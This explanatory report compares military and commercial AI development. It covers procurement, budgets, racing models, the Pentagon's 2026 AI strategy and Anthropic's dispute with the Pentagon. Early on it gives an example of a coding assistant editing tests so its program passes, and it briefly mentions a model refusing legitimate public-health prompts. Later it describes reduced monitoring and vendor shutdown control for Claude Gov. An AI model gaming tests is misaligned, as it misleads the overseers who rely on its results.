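# Military AI development as a source of risk distinct from commercial development

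## Military and commercial AI development compared

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces and intelligence agencies develop, adapt or use, whoever built the underlying model. For example, the US Department of Defense uses the Maven Smart System to combine data from many sensors and identify objects, such as vehicles, as they appear. Commercial AI comes from private firms that sell to businesses and the public. These firms now make the most capable systems, and armed forces buy much of the AI they use from the same few companies that make office chatbots.

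*Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group, dates the military turn to AI to 2017. American forces had long had planning software, such as a late-1980s tool for planning the movement of people and supplies, but AI was not a priority. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, to speed up its use of machine learning. In June Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which today's chatbots run. In July China's government issued a national AI plan that covered security as well as the economy. The paper suggests that the transformer may have mattered more than either government's decision, because it led to models that can switch between tasks, including military ones.

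### The basic terms

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and private firms have built nearly all of them. Google's Gemini, for example, can draft reports, translate letters and write computer programs.

Alignment is how far an AI system does what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. A coding assistant that is asked to make a program pass its tests, and edits the tests instead, is poorly aligned. Military failures of this broad kind can look more ordinary. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Many engineers would call that a "robustness" problem and keep "alignment" for cases like the coding assistant.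 President Trump's order on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026), also separates these ideas. It defines robustness, "steerability" (the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives) and "controllability" (the ability to monitor a system and correct it) individually.

A decision-support system is software that sorts data and recommends actions or targets to a human, who makes the decision. The best-known case is Israel's Lavender, which uses intercepted communications and imagery to help officers choose targets.

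The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) compares this definition with rival ones. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radar and destroys what it finds, has arguably met the definition since about 1990, though it contains nothing that people would now call advanced AI. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

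Whether a system is an autonomous weapon depends on its orders as well as its engineering. The American defence firm Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission alone, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same drone would be an autonomous weapon under different orders. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this does not oblige a human to approve each attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, because the software may select the target regardless of what carries the explosive.

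### Four ways in which a state gets AI

A state can build AI in its own laboratories. The Israeli army developed Lavender internally, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues also list a command system developed by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and a Chinese military chatbot, ChatBIT. An army that builds its own AI keeps full control and can keep the work secret, but it has to find the researchers, computing power and data. Almost no army can find enough of these to build a frontier model.

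A military can also order AI from defence contractors, as it orders aircraft, and these contractors build to its requirements from the start. ZALA Aero makes Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, and STM makes Turkey's Kargu. In the United States, newer companies such as Anduril and Palantir have joined the old aerospace firms but remain small by comparison. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, puts the new defence-technology sector's share of Pentagon contract dollars at under 1 percent. Lackey's own firm sells planning software to the military and would gain from a bigger share.

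When a state adapts a commercial model, a firm first trains the model for the general market. The state then buys access, and the firm or a contractor adjusts the model with military data, or builds military software around it, and installs it on servers secure enough for government work. Scale AI's Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model for command staff, is one example. Under Trump's order, American agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI by default, but they may customise it heavily or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. For smaller states, adaptation may be the only practical way to get a capable model. The Belfer Center group points out that they can license one from Google, Meta or OpenAI, all of which once barred military use and no longer do.

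Last, a state can direct its national firms. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" joins the civilian AI sector to the military so that each can use what the other learns, and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. The policy serves a larger aim, which Xi Jinping's government affirmed in 2020, to "intelligentize" the armed forces by building AI into them as part of a modernisation due by 2035.

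China has the legal power to direct firms, but how much fusion delivers in weapons or software mostly has to be inferred. The Belfer Center group expects long-term advantages from it but gives weak examples. In one, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek to generate military simulations, which looks like ordinary adaptation and needed no compulsion. In another, regulators made companies register algorithms that can sway public opinion, which has more to do with censorship than with war.

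All the large powers mix these methods, in different proportions. The United States mostly buys its systems, from contractors and increasingly from frontier firms. China can also buy, but its firms have less freedom to refuse. The four Russian systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list are all drones or ground vehicles rather than command software, though the list contains only public examples and is not exhaustive. Israel has built its best-known targeting software inside the army. Ukraine has combined drones from small domestic makers with data software from the American company Palantir.

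### How large the two efforts are

There is no reliable global total for military AI spending. The Belfer Center group cites an estimate of $9.2 billion for 2023, double the year before, and a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028. One American budget request already makes that forecast look too low.

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $102.5 billion for autonomy and AI, about 7 percent of its $1.45 trillion request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks the sum down as follows.

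| Item | Request | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, supply sites, training, and software that lets drones work together |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Computing centres, many of them government-owned, and portable computing for use in the field |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

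Much of this is hardware that counts as AI only under a broad definition. Software for drones that work together accounts for $4.5 billion, less than a tenth of the drone money. Still, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and could receive up to $54.6 billion in 2027, about 240 times as much. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed a full Autonomous Warfare Command. Officials were still setting deadlines for it in December, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

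The Pentagon could, however, spend far less on AI in 2027 than the headline request. The $102.5 billion belongs to a one-time package of $350 billion, and the administration was counting on a special budget bill to fund most or all of it. By July, Lackey wrote, senior Republicans on the spending committees had voiced doubts about such a bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into regular funding, but that covers missile defence and other things besides AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that in October Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for autonomous systems.

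Commercial investment is larger than military investment even if Congress grants the full request. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. The closest military equivalent is the $46 billion requested for computing infrastructure, about a ninth as much, which MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, describes as funding a multi-year effort. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the firms' data centres also do other work. But the gap helps explain why even the world's richest military buys models instead of training its own.

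Counts of projects are even less precise. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) puts the number of AI projects in the Pentagon at more than 300. Two years earlier, a senior official there cited more than 1,000 AI programs with about $1.5 billion in funding, according to GovConWire's *‘Kind of Like Electricity’*. The two figures almost certainly count different things, since the Pentagon is very unlikely to have cut its AI work by two thirds in that time, and neither supports a claim about growth.

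### Where the two overlap

The clearest case of overlap is GenAI.mil, a service that gives Pentagon staff access to frontier models, including Gemini and xAI's Grok. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, says the service reached a million users in 2026 and describes its own approach as "rapidly harnessing advanced private sector AI". (The Pentagon renamed this office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows the administration's new term for AI and does not refer to a new kind of machine.) The military also uses commercial models for more than paperwork. In June 2026, the government disclosed in court filings that a version of Grok had run inside the Maven Smart System during the war with Iran.

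When an army uses general-purpose AI, it is usually using a commercial model. Makers of drones and sensors often train small, specialised models for one job instead, and the Belfer Center group regards such models as the American military's traditional preference. The methods behind these models are still largely civilian. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find the gap between civilian and military applications unusually small in modern AI, and many of the weapons they survey rely on models and tools from civilian research.

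If Grok produces false information in an office, it may do the same in a command post. The flaw would be the same, though the results may be much worse. A distinctly military risk therefore has to come mostly from the setting, namely what people want the system for, what pressures they face, and who oversees them.

### Five questions for telling the risks apart

The answers to the five questions below show how AI development differs between a typical firm and a typical army. Real cases often fall somewhere between the two.

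A firm sells an AI model to do useful work, and if the model helps to injure someone, the firm treats that as a defect or as misuse. An army also uses AI for plenty of harmless work, such as maintenance and supply, but it wants some of its systems to help kill people and destroy things. Those systems can hurt people even when they work exactly as designed. The first goal on the CDAO's published list is "Enhancing Lethality".

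Militaries have more to fear from a rival's victory than firms do. A firm that loses to a competitor loses customers and its investors' money, and at worst it closes. A country whose army loses may lose territory, independence or a great many lives, so its leaders may accept dangers at home that they would otherwise refuse. Hegseth openly accepted this trade-off in January 2026, when he said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

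Military AI has to work against an opponent with a state's budget whose job is to defeat it. Commercial AI also has attackers, including thieves and people who try to trick a model into breaking its rules, but nearly all of its customers want it to work. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the possible causes of failure. An army can rehearse for these in peacetime, but it cannot be sure what the enemy has prepared.

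Once a firm releases an AI model, anyone with an account can probe it, and researchers, journalists and competitors do so within hours. Outsiders see much less of the training, or of models the firm keeps to itself. In the military, inspection falls mainly to officials and legislators with security clearance. The public learns what they choose to release, which is sometimes useful. In October 2026, for example, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, published a survey of officials from Pentagon AI projects, though it covered only ten of more than 300.

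Commercial and military AI differ in who can stop a system from being used. A firm's managers can withdraw a model, and courts, regulators or departing customers can push them to. An army answers to its commanders and political leaders, and in a democracy also to the legislature that funds it. Its suppliers have less and less say. Trump's order, which came months after a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI firm Anthropic over limits on the use of its model, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend or prevent its use. The order also calls for systems that officials can monitor and correct, so the systems could still be switched off, but only by people who work for the government.

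## Rivalry between states and the pressure to cut safety work

Officials who fear that a rival state will win the next war may decide they cannot wait for test results. Political scientists use the security dilemma to explain why states speed up. A simple mathematical model of racing shows why they might give up safety to do so.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn, even if no state wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard form in 1978.

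An AI arms race could start when State A gives its air-defence crews software that finds incoming aircraft faster. State B's planners see that their aircraft are now easier to shoot down, and that much the same software could pick out targets for an attack. They cannot tell which use A intends, so they assume the worse one and speed up their own programme. A's planners take this as proof that they were right to start. After a few rounds, both armies have faster weapons but neither country is safer. If they have also skipped tests to keep up, each is in danger from its own systems as well as the enemy's.

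Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied the idea to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He notes that making a rival less secure may deter an attack, but the rival's response can cause trouble. His historical example is poison gas. Germany's interest in it grew partly out of fear of French research, and both armies ended up with more suffering and no real advantage. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, asked what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the Terminators turned out to make decisions faster than humans, "even if they're bad."

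States can sometimes ease a security dilemma by observing each other's weapons. Satellites photograph missile silos and inspectors count launchers, which gives a fair idea of the threat. But AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and Scharre points out that nobody can easily count AI systems as they count ships. A model is a file that its owner can copy onto any suitable machine. A software update could allow a drone that waits for an operator to act without one, and the drone would look the same from above. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are doing civilian or military work.

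Even a full inspection would reveal less about an AI model than about a missile. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) explains that engineers cannot work out what a neural network will do by reading its code, because its behaviour comes from up to trillions of numbers learned in training. An inspector would have to test the model at length, and few governments would lend a rival their best one. So each side has to guess how capable the other's models are, and cautious planners tend to guess high.

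### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled what happens to safety when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so adding safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

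A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's strength, with the leader ahead by D. Suppose that the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by being less careful, which means cutting its own safety to just under s − D. That number is also what the gamble is worth to it, since it is the chance of a safe win. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes only if

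s − D > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader can raise its level of caution, s, as high as D/e without giving the follower a reason to gamble. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution. The table applies this limit to a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

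The technology and the lead are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how much the teams fear each other's victory, and this difference raises the risk from zero to 80 percent. The follower never overtakes the leader in any of these cases, but the leader cuts its own safety work because the follower might.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 80 percent figure is not a forecast.

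High enmity is the most plausible reason to expect worse races between states than between firms. Armstrong and colleagues do not make that comparison, though they suggest building trust between nations to lower the risk. Losing a war is far worse than losing a market, and national leaders talk about AI in those terms. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and the Trump administration's National Security Strategy, quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, states that AI "will decide the future of military power". Timing may matter too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a future one, which makes work on misalignment easier to put off.

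In the model, openness about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the paper's formulas give an average disaster risk of 67 percent when everyone's capability is public and 50 percent when nobody knows even their own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners than a leader that knows nothing. Adding competitors also raises the risk, which reaches 83 percent with five teams when capabilities are public.

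That seems to contradict the security dilemma, in which uncertainty makes states afraid. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh that suggests the opposite. In it, two firms adjust their speed over time, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Armies watch each other for decades, so this model probably fits them better than one with a single, final choice of safety level.

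### What the model leaves out

The paper lists several simplifying assumptions, such as equal enmity between all teams and no uncertainty about how safe each team is being. Two other simplifications matter more for military AI.

The model assumes a race with a finishing line and a single prize so large that coming second hardly counts. An army that gets a better AI targeting system has an edge only until the enemy copies it or finds a countermeasure, which may take months. A race to superintelligence would fit the assumption much better than most of what armies now buy, though it might also tempt states to attack preventively.

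The other assumption is that safety work always slows development. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk falls when skill matters more compared with risk-taking, because cutting corners then gains a team very little. This may often be true of weapons, since a weapon that its own side has to switch off gives no advantage. Scharre recalls in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and that after the second the military effectively took it out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

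Later models also disagree about whether fear of disaster can stop a race. In the original, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit and let each of two states choose between pausing and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is costly enough, both pause out of self-interest. At lower costs there are three other possibilities: both race, both would pause if they could trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to catch up. The pull towards racing is strongest when the two are nearly level. (Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

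*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, every player suffers the same loss from catastrophe whatever happens, so the loss cancels out of the decision and even an enormous one deters nobody. The difference seems to depend on whether a state makes itself safer by holding back. It does not if a rival is about to release something just as dangerous. But with most military AI, a state does gain some safety from its own caution. A bad targeting system mainly endangers the troops and civilians near it, so an army that tests its own system properly keeps a good part of the benefit.

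### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

Militaries have skipped tests under time pressure before. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition but ran only 33. In April 2000, the same condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case shows that a military can skip tests it knows it needs, but it provides little evidence about racing, because the pressure came from a funding deadline in Washington and not from a rival state.

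Militaries tolerate accidents that would ruin most companies. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all who died. But military equipment often has to meet tougher standards than civilian equipment, because soldiers need it to work in heat, dust and gunfire.

The best evidence about AI and rivalry is a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), which Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth calls the military AI contest an "AI arms race", writes that it will continue for the foreseeable future, and concludes that the department should fear slowness more than "imperfect alignment".

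Several of the orders that follow are relevant to safety work. The Pentagon's AI office must set metrics for how quickly it deploys systems and report on them every month. It must also get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out how they behave on military tasks. The ability to meet this deadline becomes a primary criterion when the Pentagon buys models.

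Hegseth also sets up a "Barrier Removal Board", which will meet monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes "test and evaluation and certification" as well as contracting and hiring. He tells officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must contain an "any lawful use" clause, which prevents the supplier from forbidding any military use that the law allows. This matters for safety because a supplier's limits are one of the few checks on a system that are outside the military's control.

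Hegseth probably meant "alignment" in the technical sense, though the memo does not define the word and elsewhere uses "align" in the bureaucratic sense of making policies fit together. *Off Target* takes the sentence to be about AI alignment, and the memo's next lines, on keeping up with frontier models, make that the more natural reading.

Critics of the memo are partly right but sometimes overstate their case. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. Hegseth does ask for measures of "mission impact" as well as usage, but not of reliability. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the memo never mentions the ethical use of AI, but also that it has much in common with the Biden administration's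 2023 strategy, which also pushed for fast adoption of commercial models.

The memo is good evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders want, but much weaker evidence of what its engineers have stopped doing. We can't tell from it how many tests the board has waived or whether any system has failed as a result. Still, the reasoning in the memo closely matches the reasoning described in the model. A senior official states that there is a race, infers that speed comes first, and accepts more risk from his own side's systems in exchange for that speed.

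Cutting safety work may be riskier in war than in an office. *Off Target* calls the strategy's urgency appropriate, but argues that misalignment may be more likely in national security work. War produces situations unlike anything in a model's training, and the enemy tries to produce more of them. Firms mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas military operations call for secrecy, deception and force. Waiting for a more capable model may not help, because a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong thing may just get better at finding it.

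### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Scharre argued in a 2021 article that military competition in AI is real and risky but is not an arms race. He used the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who applied the term to rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of each other. Ordinary growth was 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. American military AI spending came nowhere near this. One estimate put AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of a later interview, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and preferred the term "adoption competition", meaning a contest over which armed forces can absorb the technology.

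The spending argument is weaker than it was, because the Pentagon's 2027 request would raise autonomy and AI to about 7 percent of its budget if Congress approves it. But the two estimates count different things, so they don't show that AI spending has grown tenfold. Wallace's test also concerns total military spending and requires both sides to be reacting to each other, and an American budget request can't show what China is doing or why.

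A second group of sceptics doubts that rivalry explains much of the spending. Armies buy new technology in peacetime because it is available, as they did with radios and computers, and two armies that modernise at the same time can look as if they are racing. INSS's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, from the US National Defense University, describes how Congress's defence law for 2026 spreads AI across many programmes as part of general modernisation. The similarity between the Biden and Trump strategies also fits this view. If the sceptics are right, the pressure on testing comes largely from deadlines and budgets, as with the Osprey, and better relations with China would relieve only some of it.

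Scharre thinks that believing in a race is dangerous whether or not there is one. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) identifies the main danger as the perception of a race, which could lead every country to rush out unsafe systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that talk of a race can weaken the risk thresholds that defence systems have long had to meet. By that paper's own account, however, American nuclear researchers devised the first of the risk analyses behind those thresholds at the height of the Cold War, while their country was trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, so an arms race evidently does not have to end safety engineering.

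It is hard to prove that talk of a race between states changes how military AI is tested. Hegseth's memo is about as direct as such evidence gets, because in it he cites the race as his reason for putting speed first. But he may have wanted to cut the bureaucracy anyway and used the race to justify it.

### The argument that falling behind is worse

Hegseth's position has serious defenders, and the race model partly supports them. If a hostile state's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, accepting a moderate risk of disaster to prevent it is not irrational. Their case depends largely on whether speed of adoption decides wars. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* argues that it does once models are "good enough", because the advantage then goes to whoever first connects them to operational data and command systems. On this view, a three-month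 lead in model quality can disappear quickly.

Scharre has moved some way towards this camp. In March 2026 he wrote in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* that the Pentagon's strategy "rightly focuses on speed", though its processes for making sure that AI works would have to catch up. In his account, slow purchasing and a culture that resists change hold the American military back, not worry about ethics. If so, the Pentagon could move much faster without dropping any tests, and Hegseth's decision to list testing beside contracting as a "blocker" would look like a mistake even on Hegseth's own terms.

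Scharre observes that a slow bureaucracy does not protect against poor testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight, a decision its head of purchasing later called "acquisition malpractice".

People who put speed first often assume that the other side neglects safety. In 2021, Scharre thought Russia and China cared less about it than the United States did, and a congressional commission expected both to field less thoroughly tested systems. That may still be true of their militaries. But in China's AI industry, safety is becoming harder to dismiss as a minor concern, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the United States has a security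 interest in AI safety even if it never trusts China or slows down.

### Racing between firms

Less than seven weeks after Hegseth signed his memo, Anthropic, a leading AI company, made a similar calculation. It had promised to stop training its models if they reached a certain level of capability and it could not be sure that they were safe. On 24 February it published a new version of its safety policy without that promise (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. An executive told *Time*, in remarks quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that part of the reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The version in force since July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

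Racing is a problem in commercial development too. Firms compete for market share with hundreds of billions of dollars in company value at stake, and *Off Target* argues that this makes it hard for them to spare researchers and computing power for alignment. Progress in safety research may not solve the problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster, and finds that racing at full speed can remain a stable outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can.

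Regulators can impose the same rule on all competing firms. When automated trading began to cause sudden crashes on stock exchanges, regulators introduced rules that halt trading if prices move too fast, and every trader had to obey. Scharre uses this case to show that states, with no authority above them, would have to agree on such a rule themselves. AI firms can ask regulators for a common rule. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses as part of a proposed slowdown.

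However, the governments that could regulate AI companies are also competing with each other. US Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". According to NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, the US government has publicly committed to winning the race and has removed its predecessor's rules to move faster. Rivalry between states can therefore weaken safety work on commercial AI as well, and armies then buy the resulting models.

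### Wars between smaller powers

Most writing on AI and war is about the United States and China. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether other wars, including civil and proxy wars, deserve more attention. They examine whether such wars might lead to catastrophe by making a great-power war more likely, by making terrorism more harmful, or by making humans more likely to lose control of advanced AI. They find little support for the common assumption that smaller wars matter far less, at least for the first two pathways. They do not estimate the risk from great-power war, so they cannot compare the two, and they judge only the direction of each effect, not its size.

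Smaller wars speed up the competition by showing what works. In Ukraine, which the paper counts as a smaller war because only one side is a great power, both armies have cut the time it takes to develop new systems from years to months. One Ukrainian system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea now share what they learn. When drones proved decisive, armies elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems. This is another case of the security dilemma, but here the evidence that alarms each state comes from other countries' wars.

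Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars help military AI develop and spread, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks in Ukraine extremely expensive, and weapons that favour the defender tend to make war less attractive. They also take Scharre's objection seriously and accept that much of the new spending may be ordinary modernisation. But arms races have historically been most dangerous between states that were already rivals, as the United States and China are.

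The paper's argument about safety work is more tentative. A state in a long war loses lives and territory with every delay, so it might deploy a poorly aligned system that it would have rejected in peacetime. In the race model, a small country facing conquest may have an enmity close to 1, however modest its technology. But the pressure could also favor caution. A commander whose troops depend on a system may prefer an older one that behaves predictably, and if alignment barely reduces performance, there will be nothing to gain by skimping on it. The argument also assumes that smaller powers will get highly capable AI, and the paper does not try to predict when.

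## How governments bring commercial AI into military use

Firms that sell frontier models to militaries set conditions on how customers may use them. Google set the best-known early condition on military work in 2018 and dropped it in 2025.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help Project Maven find vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Most of its staff learned of the contract only in early 2018. Several thousand signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It would still sell the military other services, such as cybersecurity.

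The protest did not stop Project Maven. Other contractors took over the work, and Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System. The staff had won a concession in Google's promise about weapons and surveillance, but the company could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement, and did so in February 2025. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. That December, Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

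### From a usage policy to a classified network

The fullest public account of how a frontier model gets into military systems comes from a lawsuit. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes, mostly from undisputed evidence, how the Pentagon came to use Anthropic's model Claude.

The process starts with the firm's usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do. Anthropic wrote a looser policy for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026, the Pentagon policy allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

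Anthropic also adapted the model. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. That year, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. An agency might want an adapted model to avoid such refusals, because a public health agency may well need answers that a model should not give to the general public.

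| Layer of protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuses some requests | Tailored to national security work |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Full list of restrictions | Shorter list, with the limits on surveillance and weapons |

Before a new Anthropic model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests. Anthropic then hands the model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and after that it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself. If Anthropic wants it to behave differently, it has to train a replacement, which goes through testing again.

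The two limits in the usage policy were therefore promises by the customer, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If an officer had used Claude to run a surveillance programme, the company would not have known unless somebody told it.

The Pentagon therefore had a model with fewer restrictions than the public version well before any dispute. Much of this loosening was sensible, and it caused little friction for two years. The government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both limits were in force.

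### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar awards that summer. In the autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to replace all its restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. Hegseth's January strategy made the clause compulsory.

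Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge in San Francisco later observed that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it.

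Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

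A bank or an airline that buys AI can also demand special terms and leave if it doesn't get them, but it cannot forbid thousands of other companies to deal with the supplier. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's $200 million maximum. Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from this threat to its other business.

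Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the firm. In Washington, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the other label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing military purchases "during an active military conflict". It upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one.

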